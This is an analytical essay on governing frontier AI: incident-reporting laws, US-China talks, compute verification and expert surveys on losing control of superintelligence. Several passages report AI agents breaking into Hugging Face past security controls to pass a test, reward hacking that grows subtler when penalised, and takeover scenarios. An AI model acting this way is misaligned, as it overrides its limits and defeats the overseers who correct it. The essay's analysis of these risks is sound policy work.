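The European Union's AI Act gives public officials the strongest power over frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for the first incident report: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms.

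Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information, evaluate a model and require fixes. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market, or fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. A recent amendment to the Act postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties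 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European fine of 3 percent is about eleven days' sales, while an American fine of $1 million is about ten minutes' sales. The European fine could change a decision about a major model. The American fines could matter mainly through publicity or if violations add up.

California's requirement to follow a published framework gives company promises some legal force, because a developer that ignored its own framework could face a penalty. But the developer can change the framework, and so remove any pledge to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

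The laws require companies to report incidents, but they also define incidents more narrowly than the voluntary practices, which impose no such duty. In California, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company's lawyers could argue that the company didn't have to report it.

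The European law is also weaker on models that stay inside a laboratory, because it mainly covers models that companies place on the market. A developer could use a model to improve its successors for months before selling any of them, and lawyers could dispute how many of the Act's duties applied during that time. California does better by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the state does not examine the models itself.

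None of these laws limits recursive self-improvement or requires a company to get permission before starting a training run. The Commission can withdraw a model only from the European market, so a company that lost its European customers could continue training in the United States.

### Agreements between governments

The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. A channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI agent attacked a network and nobody knew who was running it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, nobody knew who was running the agent for several days. The channel would not let either side inspect the other's laboratories.

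A group of heads of state went further in September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Finnish president's office published. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) says this was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies cannot manage the risks of AI alone. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI. He reports that world leaders have also called for an international institution to govern AI.

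Brakel thinks this is too little. He supports a request by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, that governments press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. A declaration cannot be enforced, and the leading companies are in the United States and China, so its effect depends mostly on those two governments. Brakel therefore wants governments to invest in technology for checking what AI hardware is doing as well, so that a future agreement between the two countries would be possible.

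### Checking that a rival has slowed down

An agreement to slow down would need a way to catch cheating. Without examining the software, monitors can track how many advanced chips a country has and how much power its data centres use, and inspectors can look inside the data centres.

**Chips.** Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could record each one at the factory and follow it to a data centre. These records would give an upper limit on how much computing a country could do, but they would miss chips that buyers acquired before the count began or smuggled later. Even a small share of hidden chips could do a lot of computing. Suppose a country declares a million chips and hides another 20,000. If each hidden chip carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what a good AI chip from 2023 achieves, together they would pass the AI Act's threshold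 of 10^25 operations in about two weeks.

**Power.** At 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling, those 20,000 chips would use 30 megawatts. A data centre with a million chips would use 1,500 megawatts and be hard to hide from anyone who could watch its substations or photograph its cooling equipment. A 30-megawatt site could be mistaken for a large factory. It is also hard to tell from power readings what the chips are being used for. A data centre where AI agents do research all day can look much like one that answers customers' questions, because both mostly run models that are already trained.

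**Inspection.** To know what the chips are doing, inspectors would need access to records of the jobs the chips run, but they could check a random sample. If 1 percent of the jobs broke the agreement, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. This assumes that the records are complete and that inspectors would recognise a forbidden job. Companies and governments would resist because the records contain commercial and military secrets. Researchers hope to build chips or attached devices that can prove what kind of job ran without revealing the details. Brakel wants governments to fund this work.

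Better software would gradually weaken any limit based on chips. If software efficiency triples each year, the 20,000 hidden chips can do as much after two years as 180,000 could at the start. An agreement would have to lower its limits regularly or count research progress as well as computing power.

OpenAI has suggested one such measure, perplexity, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word, or part of a word, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI published how perplexity had changed over time for its base models, which come out of pretraining. Companies could agree to limit how quickly it falls. But each company would calculate its own figure, and later training can make a model much more capable at research without improving its base model's predictions.

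Verification looks feasible for very large training runs but weak for the algorithmic research that would drive a software explosion. This favours an early agreement, while progress still requires enormous data centres that inspectors can count.

### The case against slowing down

The administration's main argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead and with it any influence over how people use a superintelligence. If the United States is six months ahead and China keeps its present pace, American developers working at half speed for a year would lose six months, which is the whole lead. A one-time delay of six weeks would use up about a quarter of it.

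Trump also doubts that the danger is real. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them. His officials add that rules written too early could hold back useful products, and Nguyen shares the worry that large companies might shape rules to keep out competitors. For example, OpenAI could easily afford a $100 million licence that would put a small rival out of business.

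Amodei accepts part of this case. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also points to the benefits people would lose by waiting, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean a million more deaths. To offset them, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by at least one in 8,000.

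Amodei wants to lengthen America's lead over China by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stopping remote access from China to data centres, and protecting companies' algorithms. A longer lead would give American developers time to be more careful. This might work for a while, but it would also make China less willing to join an agreement, which is the only way to slow both countries at once.

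A RAND Corporation strategy paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, lists whether restraint is feasible as one of five open questions. If countries can't cooperate on limits, anyone who wants restraint has to impose it by force. RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open by funding better visibility into computing power, tools to verify agreements and crisis plans now. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the country is focused almost entirely on speed.

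Christiano argues for slowing down now on similar grounds, because he thinks companies and governments do not yet have the security and risk management they would need to slow down later. Building that capacity need not reduce the United States' lead over China by much. Requiring companies to report incidents within a day would not delay training runs, and auditors can work while research continues. Competition with China is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against measures like these.

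The administration's argument also depends on the leading country being able to prevent theft of what it has built. A spy who copied a model's weights would erase a six-month lead in an afternoon. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to make such theft harder, so a short delay can also protect the lead.

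## What experts expect and why they disagree

The risk that people will lose control of a superintelligence helps determine how long a delay is worth accepting. Researchers have asked thousands of experts when AI will match human abilities and how likely a disaster is, but they have rarely asked whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves.

### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists.

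The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a survey about artificial general intelligence, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel's definition is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

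These dates suggest when people might need better control methods, but not whether the methods would work. The panel's next survey, from 19 May to 10 June, was more relevant to that question because it covered the risk of AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of all people within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

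In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. It published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. The median researcher gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

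Two other surveys asked about nearer dates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted a panel of 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the panel's estimate of catastrophic harm. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The table also includes the panel's overall estimates, taken from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a summary of a Bloomberg article.

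| Who answered | What the question covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 5% (median) |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2.4% (median) |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% (median) |
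| Saeri and colleagues' experts | AI causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| Cybernews' researchers | Self-improving AI poses a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible |

None of these answers measures how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence if somebody builds one. Suppose one expert thinks there is an 80 percent chance that somebody will build one, a 12.5 percent chance that people will then lose control, and a 50 percent chance that this will kill a tenth of humanity. Another thinks a superintelligence is only 10 percent likely but certain to escape control, with the same 50 percent chance of mass death if it does. Both would answer 5 percent, even though only the first expects people to keep control. The panel's question also includes disasters in which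 people deliberately use AI to kill, and excludes a takeover in which few people die.

A low estimate of the risk may also assume that people will act in time. The median expert on the panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If an estimate is low because it assumes governments will step in, it doesn't support the argument that they don't need to.

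### How much the wording matters

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked one group of researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked another group more directly about control, specifying human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10 percent. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, and the wording or chance differences between the groups must have affected the answers.

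Forecast dates depend even more on wording. In the 2024 round, the median date was 2042 for machines doing every task better than humans, but 2098 for machines being able to fully automate every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised an earlier round of the survey for a question that promotes the idea of AI as a threat to human survival. People who worry about that threat might also be more likely to reply. When AI Impacts checked for this in 2023, most groups had replied at similar rates, which makes a large bias less likely. The sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less. All the answers also predate the incidents and measurements of 2026.

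The researchers also disagree widely with each other. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the risk at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 25 percent or more. The median of 10 percent does not reflect a consensus, since most of these researchers gave a quite different number.

### People who think control would probably fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the most pessimistic well-known position. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, which can leave it with goals that produce good behaviour in training but different behaviour in new conditions. A superintelligence with such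 goals would have both a reason and the ability to stop people from changing it. Developers could practise only on weaker systems, and if their methods failed on the first superintelligence, they could not try again.

The argument gives good reasons to expect control to be difficult, but it supports near-certain disaster less well. That conclusion requires every step to hold: the system's goals have to differ from people's goals in a way that matters, people have to miss the difference, and weaker systems must not have helped people fix the problem first.

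Christiano is less certain. He puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if AI is developed in the fastest and easiest way. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions people make today, and nobody can stop them. He hopes the real probability is much lower, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high with realistic policies. He expects much of the risk within three years, and some of it within six to twelve months.

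He bases his view largely on reward hacking, which training can encourage because it rewards high scores. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more carefully. He also says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could produce a probability, so any number is a subjective opinion.

Some people inside the companies are nearly as worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He said researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, although he considers the risk from today's models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance did not seem unreasonable. Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio,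 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote a paper with others in September 2026, so people who build frontier systems and prominent outside critics can agree on some points.

In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of unconstrained AI self-improvement or of the superintelligence it produced. Common Dreams reports that he rejected a "handover" of society to AI and questioned the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. He believes a good outcome is possible, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or ask the government to require it to.

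### People who expect control to hold

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he thinks they therefore don't properly understand the physical world and can't plan in it. If he is right, researchers still have to invent the kind of system that could become superintelligent, and they would have time to develop controls as they do so.

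LeCun's argument is more about how and when superintelligence will arrive than about whether humans can control it. A language model that can't load a dishwasher could still automate a lot of AI research, and that research might produce the different kind of system he has in mind.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic shut-offs, even if alignment remains imperfect. Their argument does not rely on a technical barrier. They distinguish capability from power, because a clever system can do little until people connect it to something important. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories and institutions had to adapt. They also expect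 companies to avoid poorly controlled AI because it would make too many costly errors.

Their argument is strongest for AI that hospitals, banks and other organisations choose to adopt, and weaker inside a laboratory, where a model can affect its successors before any customer uses it. OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, so withholding access depends on security that can enforce it.

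### The premises they disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, traced such disputes to particular premises. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and March 2026. They then compared 7,477 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk to find the disagreements at the root of each conflict. About 40 percent of these disagreements were over cause and effect, 26 percent over forecasts, 19 percent over current facts and only 11 percent over values.

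Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and some may have left out their real reasons. Still, the result is encouraging because evidence can change people's forecasts more easily than their values.

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He and LeCun both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Their main disagreement is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements follow from it. LeCun should become more worried if research led by language models keeps accelerating and the models start choosing good research directions themselves. Wang and Christiano should move their predicted dates later if models lead more and more of the work but the measured pace of progress returns to its earlier rate.

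**Resistance to correction.** Some optimists on the podcast argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, such as the drive to survive, because people design it. Pessimists replied that a system could resist people simply because they stood in the way of its goal. The Hugging Face case partly supports each side. The agents got past security controls to pass a test, without any apparent drive for power, but they rarely tried to evade people. The optimists should reconsider if an agent disables its own shut-off during ordinary work without a tester prompting it. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less certain if several generations of increasingly capable models accept correction when they have a real chance to avoid it and no sign of being tested.

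LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures to harmful AI, as they have to earlier technologies, with good AI systems blocking attacks by bad ones much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction. It therefore matters whether small failures come first and whether people learn from them. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about this, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

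OpenAI restarted its tests despite having had several warnings before July 2026. That is evidence against the hopeful view, although the companies' repair of most of the damage supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor should reconsider if an agent causes lasting harm while all the usual safeguards are working. Those who expect no second chance should reconsider if companies catch each new kind of failure sooner than the last, even as their models become more capable.

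**Coordination.** Even people who agree about the danger disagree about whether rivals can hold back together. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, which assumes that governments could enforce one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, says each company is afraid to slow down because a rival could keep going. LeCun finds it reassuring that breakthroughs spread quickly, because no single developer could then gain a lasting advantage. But if a dangerous breakthrough spreads, more developers have to hold back.

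If a company kept to a pause that was hurting its business, even as a competitor released a better model, that would be strong evidence that restraint is possible. If the leading companies instead dropped their commitments one after another as competition increased, anyone relying on voluntary coordination should change their mind.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Experts have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025, but that both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at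 the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The 2026 panel may also have underestimated progress on one question. In April, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability would take a skilled person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, just short of the forecast with more than seven months left.

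In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date by which experts expect machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed. If forecasters kept noticing that their dates were too late, they should have started correcting for it.

People who expected rapid progress have done better on some questions than on others. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its forecasting exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their success with benchmarks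 is a reason to take their dates seriously, but it is little evidence that they are right about extinction, and nobody has a record of forecasting whether people can control a superintelligence.

Discussion does not seem to settle that question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people with opposing views discussed their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured work between opposing experts brought little convergence.

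Most of the people in this debate also have something at stake. Companies that warn about their own products may gain from looking powerful, or from rules that small competitors can't afford. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds an alternative to large language models. Yudkowsky and Soares work for an institute that depends on donors who share their concern. Narayanan and Kapoor are well known for criticising AI hype. Christiano runs an alignment research centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

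These interests do not show that anyone is wrong, but some statements go against them more than others. Wang's call for the whole industry to change puts little burden on Meta unless Meta changes too. Hubinger told the public that his field has no plan for aligning the kind of system his employer may build, which is harder to explain as advertising.
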